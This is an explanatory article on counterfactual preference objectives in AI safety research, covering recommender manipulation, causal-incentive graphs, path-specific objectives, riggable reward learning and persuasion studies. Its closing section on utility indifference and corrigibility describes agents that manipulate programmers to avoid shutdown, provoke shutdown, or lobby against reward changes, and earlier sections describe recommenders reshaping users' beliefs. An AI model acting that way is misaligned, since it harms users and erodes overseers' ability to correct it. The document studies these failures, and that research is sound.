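# Failure modes of AI agents trained on counterfactual preferences

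## Why train an AI on the preferences people would have had

A counterfactual preference objective scores an AI system by the preferences people would have had if the system had acted differently. The more common practice is to score a system by the preferences people actually hold after it has acted, which lets the system earn a higher score by changing what they want. A counterfactual objective is meant to prevent this. The formal work on the idea is part of AI safety research and mostly dates from 2015 to 2024. Its standard example is a program that recommends content.

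### How a recommender gains by changing its readers

A program that picks news stories for a reader might receive one point for every click. The points are its reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose stories based on what it has observed about the reader. Training repeatedly adjusts that rule to increase the expected total reward.

The program can collect more clicks by finding stories that suit the reader's tastes, or by showing stories that shift those tastes toward something easier to supply. The reward is the same either way. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) points out that a recommender can perform well by making its users' preferences more predictable instead of catering to them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this could happen through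 emotion, because if an agitated reader's clicks are easier to predict, posts that agitate the reader increase the program's later reward.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a numerical example of such a case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. At each step, a system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob dislikes such content at the start, so the first exposure scores −100 points. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores 100. Over ten steps of exposure, the system earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 points. For any run longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to expose Bob every time, although the original Bob would have wanted never to see the material.

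The numbers are made up, so the example shows only that a reward can favour influence, not how often real rewards do. The structure is realistic, though. As Carroll and colleagues note, when a recommender is trained on engagement over many steps, each click depends on the reader's tastes at that moment, which earlier posts may have changed.

### Evidence that AI systems change opinions

This matters only if such systems can influence people. The largest measurements concern chatbots, not news feeds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They instructed each model to argue for a set position, and participants rated their agreement on a percentage scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version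 of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.76 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. When the team contacted participants from one experiment a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Written messages of 200 words also changed opinions, but GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation.

One part of the study approximates training on a reward. The team built a second model to predict how far a reply would shift a participant's belief, generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of openly available models, and raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9. For models that commercial developers had already trained heavily, the gain was only about 0.63 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make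 their claims less accurate.

Newer models are even more persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations and found the AI systems reliably more persuasive.

The main qualification comes from a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, the chatbot had instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in conversation. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. On a yes-or-no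 version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

A lack of opportunity seems to have limited persuasion. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the stealth group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. When the same team paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that quietly favoured it, attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds strong effects in studies but no evidence of them so far in real-world use.

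It is unclear how far this reassurance extends to recommenders. A recommender chooses what the reader sees, so it does not have to wait for a topic to come up, but a headline is probably less persuasive than a tailored argument. These experiments also used models explicitly instructed or trained to persuade, whereas a recommender rewarded for clicks is neither. Causal graphs can help show whether that reward still creates an incentive to persuade.

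### The recommender as a causal graph

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, where each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also marks which variable is an agent's decision and which is its reward. ("Agent" here means any system that chooses actions to raise a reward.) For the news program, three variables are enough:

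- the posts it shows (the decision);
- the reader's opinions after seeing them;
- the reader's clicks (the reward).

In the diagram, arrows run from posts to both opinions and clicks, and from opinions to clicks. A fuller version adds the reader's original opinions, which affect their later opinions. The program estimates these original opinions before choosing posts.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, and the variables that depend on it change accordingly. A counterfactual asks what would have happened under an intervention, given what actually happened. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality*, illustrate the difference with a lawn. It rains on 30% of days, the sprinkler runs whenever it is not raining, and the grass turns green if it gets water from either source. If someone switches the sprinkler off on a random day, the grass has a 30% chance of turning green.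 But if the sprinkler ran on a particular day and the grass turned green, the grass would not have turned green with the sprinkler off, because the sprinkler runs only when it is not raining. The counterfactual keeps the background facts of that day. A counterfactual about a reader likewise keeps everything about that reader fixed except the posts and whatever follows from them.

Counterfactuals make it possible to define exactly when an agent gains from changing something. An agent has a control incentive over a variable (the papers say "instrumental control incentive") if changing that variable is a way for it to score higher. In an invented example, a month of mixed news gets 50 clicks per 100 stories and leaves the reader's opinions unchanged, while a month of outrage gets 70 and hardens them. Outrage is the best policy for an agent scored on clicks. But if the reader saw the same outrage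 stories with the opinions that mixed news would have left, they would click on only 30. Outrage scores higher only because it changes the reader's opinions, so the agent has a control incentive over them.

In symbols, let $U$ be the clicks, $O$ the opinions, and $O_d$ the opinions that some other choice of posts $d$ would have produced. Then $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks on the posts actually shown, from a reader with opinions $O_d$. There is a control incentive over opinions if, under every optimal policy, some $d$ makes

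$$\mathbb{E}[U_{O_d} \mid \text{what the agent observed}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{what the agent observed}].$$

*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, offers a more intuitive reading, in which the agent hypothetically makes its decision twice. One copy of the decision affects the world only through the reader's opinions, and the other affects everything else. The incentive exists if the first copy affects the reward.

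The definition accounts for what an agent can do. Carey, Langlois and colleagues introduced it in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) because an earlier definition did not. Under the earlier definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

Testing whether a control incentive is possible can also be done without numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that a graph allows a control incentive over a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. If no path leads from the decision to the variable, a different decision would have left the variable unchanged. If no path leads from the variable to the reward, changing the variable leaves the reward unchanged. Either way, the swap has no effect. Conversely, they show that for any graph with such a path, some set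 of numbers compatible with the graph produces the incentive.

In the news example, the path posts → opinions → clicks passes the test. The reader's original opinions are not on any such path, because no arrow leads from the posts to them.

The test can therefore rule out an incentive when the graph has no path, but finding a path shows only that an incentive is possible. The test doesn't measure the incentive's strength, and it is reliable only if the graph is accurate. It also covers only one decision, so an analyst can apply it to a program that picks posts every day for a year only by treating the program's whole policy as one choice or by holding the other days' choices fixed.

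### Influence without an incentive

An agent can change people without gaining anything from the change. For example, we could change one of the invented numbers so that a reader with unhardened opinions would also click on 70 of the 100 outrage stories. Outrage is still the best policy and still hardens the reader's opinions, but swapping the unhardened opinions back in would no longer reduce clicks. The agent therefore no longer has a control incentive, and the hardening is a side effect, meaning an influence from which the agent gains nothing under its objective.

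*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the example of persuasive videos that a user would have clicked on before any change in their preferences. To cover such cases, it defines a broader "impact incentive", which is present when every optimal policy gives a variable a different value than it would have under some baseline policy, for whatever reason. The graphical test is also looser, because the decision must affect both the variable and the reward, but the two need not lie on the same path.

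The reverse also happens. The stealth chatbot in the field experiment had instructions to change minds and mostly failed to.

Training an agent on the preferences people would have had is meant to remove its incentive to change their preferences. Farquhar and colleagues describe preferences as a delicate state, meaning a part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, which means that an agent with no incentive to change it is unlikely to harm it. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are influenced in many directions. Proving that a given system is stable remains an open problem.

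### The remedy and how it fails

Designers cannot stop posts from changing readers' opinions, but they can stop those changes from affecting the program's reward. To do this, they can reward the program for the clicks its reader would have given if the posts had not changed the reader's preferences.

With the first set of invented numbers, mixed news now scores 50 and outrage scores 30, so the program shows mixed news. It still scores higher when it finds stories the reader would like.

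As a substitute reward, Everitt and colleagues propose the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. They warn that this model must reflect the user's original opinions, without the influence of earlier posts. Carey instead imagines a user who has seen inert posts, which change nobody's preferences. Showing inert posts is a simple example of a baseline policy, the default behaviour that defines what people would have wanted.

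Farquhar and colleagues prefer an agent with no systematic incentive to manipulate preferences. Rewarding the agent for giving readers good preferences would still encourage manipulation, and somebody would have to decide which preferences are good. Their approach also differs from training an agent to keep preferences constant, which would give it a reason to stop people from changing their minds.

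The remedy can fail in five ways. An agent that plans around preferences people do not have may act on false beliefs about the actual world. Its estimate of those preferences may be wrong, since nobody can observe what a reader would have wanted after a different month of news. It may ignore real changes of mind, including ones the reader welcomes. It may keep influencing people in ways the objective does not rule out. And if the target preferences are recomputed as the situation changes, the agent's later choices may undo its earlier plans.

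## How a counterfactual preference objective is built

Designers build a counterfactual preference objective in four steps. For the news program, they:

1. choose the delicate state, here the reader's preferences;
2. choose a baseline policy, such as showing inert posts;
3. predict the preferences that the baseline policy would have produced;
4. score the posts the program actually shows by those predicted preferences.

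The last step combines the posts from the world where the program chooses freely with the readers' preferences from the world where it followed the baseline. Nobody can observe this combination, so the program has to calculate its score from a model of how readers behave.

### Cats and pandas

A comment on Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's post *Counterfactual control incentives* describes a case in which the method works. A site's program suggests five posts in turn, each linked at the bottom of the one before. A reader who doesn't click leaves the site. The program earns one point per click.

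The reader clicks a link to a cat post with probability 0.5. They click the first link to a panda post with probability only 0.4, but reading that post makes them so fond of pandas that they click every panda link afterwards.

With five cat posts, the reader reaches each link only by clicking all the earlier ones, so the expected number of clicks is

$$0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 + 0.5^5 \approx 0.97.$$

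With five panda posts, 60% of readers leave immediately and 40% click all five links, for an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 clicks per reader. A program trained on ordinary clicks therefore shows the panda posts.

Now suppose the designers hold the reader's tastes at what they were before the first post. Every panda link then has a 0.4 chance of a click, and the expected number falls to

$$0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + 0.4^4 + 0.4^5 \approx 0.66.$$

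Cat posts do not change anyone's tastes, so they still score 0.97, and the program shows them. As a result, the site loses about half its clicks.

The result depends on the numbers. If readers clicked the first panda link with probability 0.6, pandas would score 1.38 with tastes held fixed. The program would then show pandas, and readers would become panda enthusiasts as a side effect.

### Choosing the delicate state

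Farquhar and colleagues divide the world into a delicate part and a robust part. One of the two conditions for calling something delicate is that designers are unable or unwilling to write a reward for it, and they give several reasons why this might happen. There may be no ethical ranking of its possible states, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe one. The agent may be able to disable the reward, as when the delicate state is the reward program itself. The reward may be illegal, as with one for deliberately influencing a market price. Or the designers may want to keep roles separate, as judges do when they apply the law without regard to political consequences. The first two reasons fit best when the delicate state is people's preferences.

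The agent may still use whatever the designers leave in the robust part as a means to a higher score. In their simulated recommender, Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate but users' loyalty to the site as robust, because they assume a site may fairly build loyalty through good service. A designer worried about compulsive use would treat loyalty as delicate too.

In their simplest example, which doesn't involve preferences, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to earn the 10 points.

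The designers could instead treat the person's position as delicate, and score every plan as if the person stayed where they are. Pushing the person then gains nothing, because the short way remains blocked in the agent's calculation, so the agent takes the long way for 1 point. The designers intend this low score, because the original reward left out the person's welfare. But if the person has already fallen in by accident when the agent decides, the agent takes the short way. The agent therefore has no reason to change the delicate state, though it will use a change that has already happened.

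### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues put this into a formula. Let $a$ be the action under consideration, $\bar a$ a default action, and $\pi$ the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards. Let $\mathbf{Z}$ be the delicate state at all later times, and let $\epsilon$ stand for all the background facts and chance events that the agent doesn't control. The score of action $a$ is

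$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon).$$

This is the total reward that would follow if the agent took action $a$ while the delicate state developed as it would have after $\bar a$. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected score. In the panda example, $a$ is the sequence of panda posts, $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is the reader's original taste at every step, and the expected score is 0.66. The background facts $\epsilon$ are the same in both worlds.

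The objective is path-specific because it counts only an action's effects along chosen causal paths. In the causal graph, the designers delete every arrow to later preferences from the agent's actions and from the robust state. They then feed in the preferences from the default world.

Deleting only the direct arrows would still let the agent influence the reader's preferences indirectly. For example, it could show posts that draw the reader's more excitable friends onto the site, and those friends could change the reader's tastes. Deleting both sets of arrows leaves no path from the agent's action to the reader's preferences, so by the graphical test the agent has no control incentive over them.

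The formula defines the score but gives no way to measure it. When there is more than one time step, experiments alone cannot in general determine the score, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

### Where the baseline comes from

The idea predates its application to recommenders. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor (2016) formalised a suggestion by Chris Olah. An agent might rewrite the program that computes its reward. Olah and Taylor wanted the agent to maximise the reward while ignoring any effect its actions had through that program. Taylor compares the result to utility indifference, a method of making an agent neutral about whether a particular event happens.

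In this version the agent's own behaviour is the baseline. Let $B$ be the channel to ignore, $C$ the outcome, and $d$ and $d'$ two probability distributions over actions. The agent draws one action, $A$, from $d$ and another, $A'$, from $d'$. Action $A$ determines the channel, and $A'$ determines everything else:

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\,[U(C)], \quad B \sim P(B \mid do(A)), \quad C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

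Here $do$ marks an intervention. A distribution $d$ is optimal if no $d'$ scores higher while the channel continues to follow $d$. The definition is circular because the agent's behaviour must be the best response to a channel its own behaviour produced. Taylor shows that a solution always exists if the agent may randomise.

The solution can be odd. In Taylor's example, an agent can shut down at once or make ten paperclips, after which a human presses its shutdown button. The agent can also press the button itself or destroy it, but neither benefits it. If nobody presses the button, the agent scores one point per paperclip. If somebody does, it scores 10 for having shut down at once and 0 for having made paperclips.

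If the agent shuts down, nobody presses the button, and with the button held at "not pressed" it would have done better to make paperclips. If it makes paperclips, the human presses the button, and with the button held at "pressed" it would have done better to shut down. Neither choice is stable, so the agent has to choose between them at random, with equal probability. With the chance of a press held at 50%, each action has an expected score of 5. In the actual game both score 0, because shutting down produces no paperclips and no press, while making paperclips triggers the press.

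*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor's post, proposes making the channel independent of the agent's action in the calculation. This also requires an implicit distribution over actions to determine how likely each value of the channel is. Designers who want to ignore a channel must therefore choose a baseline, but they can choose one that doesn't depend on what the agent ends up doing.

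### Three ways to set the preferences

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three such baselines. A hypothetical example shows how they differ. A reader follows football closely during the World Cup, and the program is planning the reader's stories for the following autumn.

| Baseline | Tastes used to score the autumn's stories | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen preferences | The reader's tastes in July | A record of those tastes, and little natural change |
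| Assumed drift | July's tastes, adjusted by a rule such as "interest in football halves every month" | Knowledge of how tastes usually change |
| Simulated baseline policy | The tastes the reader would have had after, say, a summer of inert posts | A model of the whole system, good enough to run under a different policy |

Let $z_t$ and $s_t$ be the current delicate and robust states, and $\bar z$ the value the designers insert for the delicate state $n$ steps ahead. Freezing sets $\bar z = z_t$. Assumed drift draws $\bar z$ from a rule $\hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$ written by the designers. Simulating a baseline policy $\bar\pi$ draws it from $p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$, the distribution that would result from following $\bar\pi$ for $n$ steps. The inserted value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If the designers replace $\bar\pi$ with the agent's own policy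 $\pi$, they recover the ordinary objective, and the control incentive returns.

Farquhar and colleagues consider the simulated policy the most principled of the three and the other two heuristics. They tested all three in a recommender simulation. The frozen version used each user's starting preferences, and the drift version assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grew slightly at every step. The simulated policy recommended articles at random. All three reduced the change in users' preferences by similar amounts, though the simulated policy reduced it marginally more. None added more than 15% to training time.

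That near-tie is weak evidence about which to use elsewhere, because it comes from one simulation with simple rules for how tastes change. Even the random baseline's recommendations shift users' tastes, because users in the simulation become more interested in whatever they see.

### Counterfactual reward functions

Freezing has a clear drawback when the current preferences, or the agent's record of them, are wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that moves rocks and diamonds around a grid, with a reward function that a user can correct over time. The user wants diamonds, but the initial function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the function changes to reward diamonds instead. The agent can also rewrite the function itself by stepping on certain squares, so an ordinary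 agent makes it reward both and collects everything. An agent with the initial function permanently frozen would keep collecting rocks.

The counterfactual agent uses the reward function that would have been in force if it had followed a fixed policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. If this policy is to walk to the user and stay there, the agent predicts that the user would have corrected the reward function, so it collects diamonds. In this case, the baseline includes a correction that the designers want.

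The causal graph for this agent is a twin network, which has two copies of most variables. One copy follows the agent's actual actions and the other follows $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, while both share the same background facts, including what the user really intends. To evaluate a possible policy at step $t$, the agent:

1. predicts the states and reward-function updates that the policy would lead to;
2. infers from them what the user intends;
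3. simulates the reward functions $\tilde\Theta_i$ that $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ would have led to;
4. scores the predicted actual states $S_i$ with those functions:

$$\sum_{i=t}^{m} R(S_i; \tilde\Theta_i).$$

It then follows the policy with the highest average score.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that this agent's only remaining incentive to influence the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. They note that acting on this incentive could still go wrong, for example if the agent interrogates the user by force. The result assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world and reveals nothing about how the world works, and that the reward at each step depends only on the state at that step.

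The assumption that the reward function does not affect the rest of the world is reasonable for a program on a computer, but not for a person's preferences, which affect what the person does next. The assumption fails in the panda example. If the designers value each post read at its original click probability, a cat post is worth 0.5 and a panda post 0.4. Readers shown pandas would read 2.0 posts on average, because their tastes change and they stay, for a total value of 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8. Readers shown cats would read 0.97 posts, for a total of 0.97 × 0.5 ≈ 0.48. The program therefore still shows pandas, even though it scores every post by the original preferences.

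The path-specific objective avoids this by using the reader's original tastes to model their behaviour as well as to compute the score. The imagined reader is therefore no more likely to stay for the second panda post than for the first. A designer who says only that the system uses people's original preferences has left out an important detail, namely whether it uses them for both purposes or only for the score.

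### Changing preferences in general

Carroll and colleagues offer a common notation for comparing such objectives. Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process instead has a family of reward functions, $R_\theta$, one for each cognitive state $\theta$ the person could be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the state $s$ and the cognitive state $\theta$.

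Two versions of the same person can then disagree about the same event, so the designers have to decide whose evaluation counts. Let $x_t$ be the event at step $t$: the state, the action taken in it, and the state that follows. A run's score is the sum over its steps, and Carroll and colleagues' options include:

- real-time reward, which uses the person's cognitive state at each moment: $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(x_t)$;
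- initial reward, which uses the cognitive state at the start throughout: $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(x_t)$;
- natural-shifts reward, which uses the cognitive states that the person would have passed through if the system had done nothing: $\sum_t \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(x_t)$.

The baseline policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ takes no action at any step. Initial reward corresponds to frozen preferences, and natural-shifts reward to a simulated baseline policy.

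Ten exposures to conspiracy theories scored 800 for Bob under real-time reward. Under initial reward, each exposure scores −100 however much Bob has come to enjoy them, so the total is −1,000 and the best policy is to do nothing. Natural-shifts reward gives the same result, because Bob would not have become a conspiracy theorist on his own. Initial and natural-shifts reward give different results for someone like the football fan, whose tastes change without the program.

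Carroll and colleagues list the path-specific objective as similar to natural-shifts reward, but the formulas differ. Natural-shifts reward applies counterfactual preferences to actual states, as the twin network does, so the panda problem can arise too. Unlike the path-specific objective, it averages over everything that might have happened to the person. Suppose war has a 50% chance of breaking out, and readers want war coverage only if it does. The path-specific formula scores war coverage in wartime by wartime tastes, because the same war happens in both worlds. The natural-shifts formula, as written, scores it by an even mix of wartime and peacetime tastes.

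### Learning that an agent cannot steer

So far the agent has known, or been able to simulate, the preferences it needs. Often it must instead learn them by asking people, and then it may benefit from choosing which questions to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines when this is possible.

The running example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the parent's answer as a goal. Banking is easy to succeed at and worth 10 points to a child who has adopted it, while medicine is harder and worth 1 point to a child who has adopted that instead.

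A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change which reward function it expects to end up with. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, since choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the career. In symbols, let $e_\rho(h_n)$ be the average reward function that a learning process $\rho$ yields after a complete history $h_n$ of actions and observations. Let $\xi$ be the agent's prior beliefs about its environment. The process is unriggable if, after every partial history $h_m$, the expectation

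$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can uncover it but not alter it. This holds if the parents always agree, because either parent will then reveal the same fact. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions $R$ in each possible environment $\mu$, such that

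$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

An unriggable process can still be open to influence, although every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if its own side loses. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

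Riggable learning can even lead the child to make a choice that is worse for either career. Suppose that asking the mother costs the child a point whichever career it ends up with. Asking the father is then better for both a future banker and a future doctor. A child that knows what each parent will say still asks the mother, because it ends up with 10 − 1 = 9 points as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor.

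Counterfactuals can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward function will be written in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write its own. If it is instead told to maximise the reward function that would have been written had nobody switched it on, writing in the envelope gains it nothing.

The general construction takes a default policy $\pi$ and, for each environment, works out what the original learning process would have concluded under that policy:

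$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

Building the objective this way makes it less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to decide a great deal in advance.

### The parent-advice experiment

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a four-by-three grid. The agent starts with a pile of money directly above it and a stethoscope directly below. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Reaching the money earns 10 points if banking is the right career, and reaching the stethoscope earns 1 point if medicine is. Each move subtracts 0.1 points.

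A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and if it asks neither, it stays evenly split between the two careers. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk east to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say. The team trained both agents 1,000 times in each situation with Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method.

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's score | Counterfactual agent's score |
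|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When the agents know that the mother will say "banker", the counterfactual agent goes to the money in one move. The standard agent's reward function changes only once it has asked her, so it spends five moves walking to her and back.

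When both parents will say "doctor", the standard agent scores higher by its own estimate if it never learns their answer. While it remains evenly split, it values the money at half of 10 points, for a total of 4.9 after one move, although the money is worth nothing under the correct reward function. Asking would leave it with a goal worth at most 1 point.

When the answers are unknown, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, for an expected score of 5.2 points. The counterfactual agent asks the mother, although she is farther away. In a final test, the parents always agreed, and both agents learned to ask the father, each scoring 5.2 points.

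The agent's score depends on which parent is right, and the experiment defines the mother's answer, the counterfactual one, as correct. It therefore shows that the construction removes the standard agent's evasions when the baseline is right, but not what happens when the baseline is wrong. If the father's answer were correct instead, in the case with unknown answers, the same payoffs would give the standard agent a score of 5.2. The counterfactual agent would still walk to the mother and follow her advice, which would match the father's answer only half the time, and it would score 2.25.

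## Planning on beliefs that are false of the actual world

An agent with the right baseline can still plan badly if its objective uses the substitute preferences to predict people's behaviour as well as to score it. The people it deals with do not have those preferences, so the agent expects behaviour that will not happen. Path-specific objectives have this problem, but counterfactual reward functions do not, because they use the substitute preferences only for scoring.

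### Scoring and predicting

Let $Z_a$ be the preferences people have after the agent's action $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ the preferences they would have had after the default action $\bar a$. Let $S_a(z)$ be everything else that follows action $a$ if people's preferences are $z$, including what they do. Let $R(s; z)$ be the score of events $s$ under preferences $z$.

| Objective | Preferences that predict behaviour | Preferences that score the result | Score of action $a$ |
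|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Actual | Actual | $R(S_a(Z_a); Z_a)$ |
| Counterfactual reward function | Actual | Counterfactual | $R(S_a(Z_a); Z_{\bar a})$ |
| Path-specific objective | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | $R(S_a(Z_{\bar a}); Z_{\bar a})$ |

In the formal definition by Farquhar and colleagues, every variable that depends on the delicate state takes its counterfactual value. This applies to the reward and also to the reader's next click or the shopper's next purchase. The resulting agent is optimal for a modified world rather than the one it acts in.

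The two counterfactual objectives agree if preferences affect nothing except the score, because $S_a(z)$ is then the same for every $z$. Everitt and colleagues, writing on reward tampering, call such a reward function "private" to the agent, but accept that this assumption may not fully hold in many settings. For example, an agent might change its own reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. Farquhar and colleagues need this assumption to treat counterfactual reward functions as a special case of their own method. The assumption does not hold for people, because their preferences affect what they do.

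### The fish order

Suppose an assistant suggests recipes to a household and orders the ingredients. The household would eat five portions of fish a week without the suggestions, but wants eight with them. The assistant loses one point for each portion wasted and one for each portion that somebody has to fetch from the shop because the fish has run out. The household dislikes waste and extra trips equally, with or without the suggestions.

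Under a counterfactual reward function, the assistant predicts that the household will want eight portions. Ordering eight scores 0 and ordering five scores −3, so it orders eight.

Under a path-specific objective, the assistant must plan as if five portions will be eaten. Ordering five scores 0, while ordering eight scores −3 because three portions would go to waste under that assumption. The assistant therefore orders five, although eight are needed, and someone has to fetch the other three.

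More data will not help. An assistant that has served thousands of households may know very well that its recipes raise the appetite for fish to eight portions. But its designers have told it to plan for a household that never saw the recipes, and more records only confirm that such a household would eat five. (If the assistant had wrongly put that figure at six, it would be making a separate mistake, in estimating the counterfactual.)

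The forecast is wrong by exactly as much as the assistant has changed the household's appetite. The error is small when preferences are stable and grows with the agent's influence on them, even if that influence is a side effect.

Removing the incentive introduces this error. The recommender in the panda example stopped recommending pandas only when it also predicted its readers' clicks from their original tastes. If an assistant chooses the recipes and the order together, and its score depends on the household's real appetite, then a path runs from recipes through appetite to score, which under the graphical test allows a control incentive. Cutting the path removes the incentive but makes the assistant's forecast wrong.

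Designers could sometimes avoid the dilemma by splitting the decision. One program would choose recipes under the path-specific objective, and another would take the recipes as given and order eight portions. The second program could safely use the true forecast, as long as a fuller fridge does not itself change anyone's tastes. A news recommender can't split its decision like this, because the same post both earns the click and changes the reader.

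### Planning as if nobody will press the button

Older work on shutting down AI systems has the same fault. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against humanity. An AI that wants to survive has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to whether it is destroyed, so that it has nothing to gain from interfering.

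*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies this in a model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent earns points for its normal task if nobody presses the button, and a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does. The fixed payoff is hard to choose.

| Action | Chance of a press | Points if nobody presses | Expected score, payoff 0 | Expected score, payoff 10 | Expected score, payoff 20 |
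|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 50% | 10 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Talk the programmers out of pressing | 10% | 9 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Provoke them into pressing | 90% | 9 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

With a payoff of 0, the agent manipulates the programmers to keep running. With a payoff of 20, it provokes them into shutting it down. Normal work is best only for payoffs between 7.75 and 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that, as long as such manipulative actions exist, a low enough payoff always favours manipulating the programmers to keep running, and a high enough payoff always favours provoking a shutdown.

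The proposed solution for the simple model sets the payoff to the most the agent could earn if nobody pressed the button, which is 10 here. No action can then score more than 10, and normal work scores 10 whatever the chance of a press. The agent therefore picks the action that would be best if nobody pressed the button.

The reference entry *utility indifference* gives a more general version. It adds an offset to the agent's score after a press, equal to the best expected score available without a press minus the best available after one. According to the entry, researchers now consider this version flawed because of an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein.

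An indifferent agent may have an entirely accurate model of the world, including a 99% chance that its shutdown button will be pressed, but the compensation makes it choose as if that chance were zero. Suppose one job is worth 10 points but leaves a dangerous mess if interrupted, while another is worth 9 and is safe to interrupt. The agent still starts the first job, because the mess doesn't reduce its payoff for shutting down.

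*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) extends indifference to an agent whose reward function people can replace through an input terminal. The agent receives compensation whenever they upload a new one. Holtman proves that this agent always takes the same next action as an agent whose current reward function will never change.

A simulated car factory shows the consequence. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After its sixth action, people upload a new reward function that subtracts 2 points for each petrol car. In one version, the agent has a single chance to stop production for a step and build equipment that raises its petrol output from 10 cars per step to 16. When the chance comes at the sixth step, the agent builds the equipment but never uses it, because petrol cars lose points from then on. Ordinary agents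 in the same simulation build the equipment only if the extra output before the change will at least make up for the lost step, although they also lobby people to delay the change.

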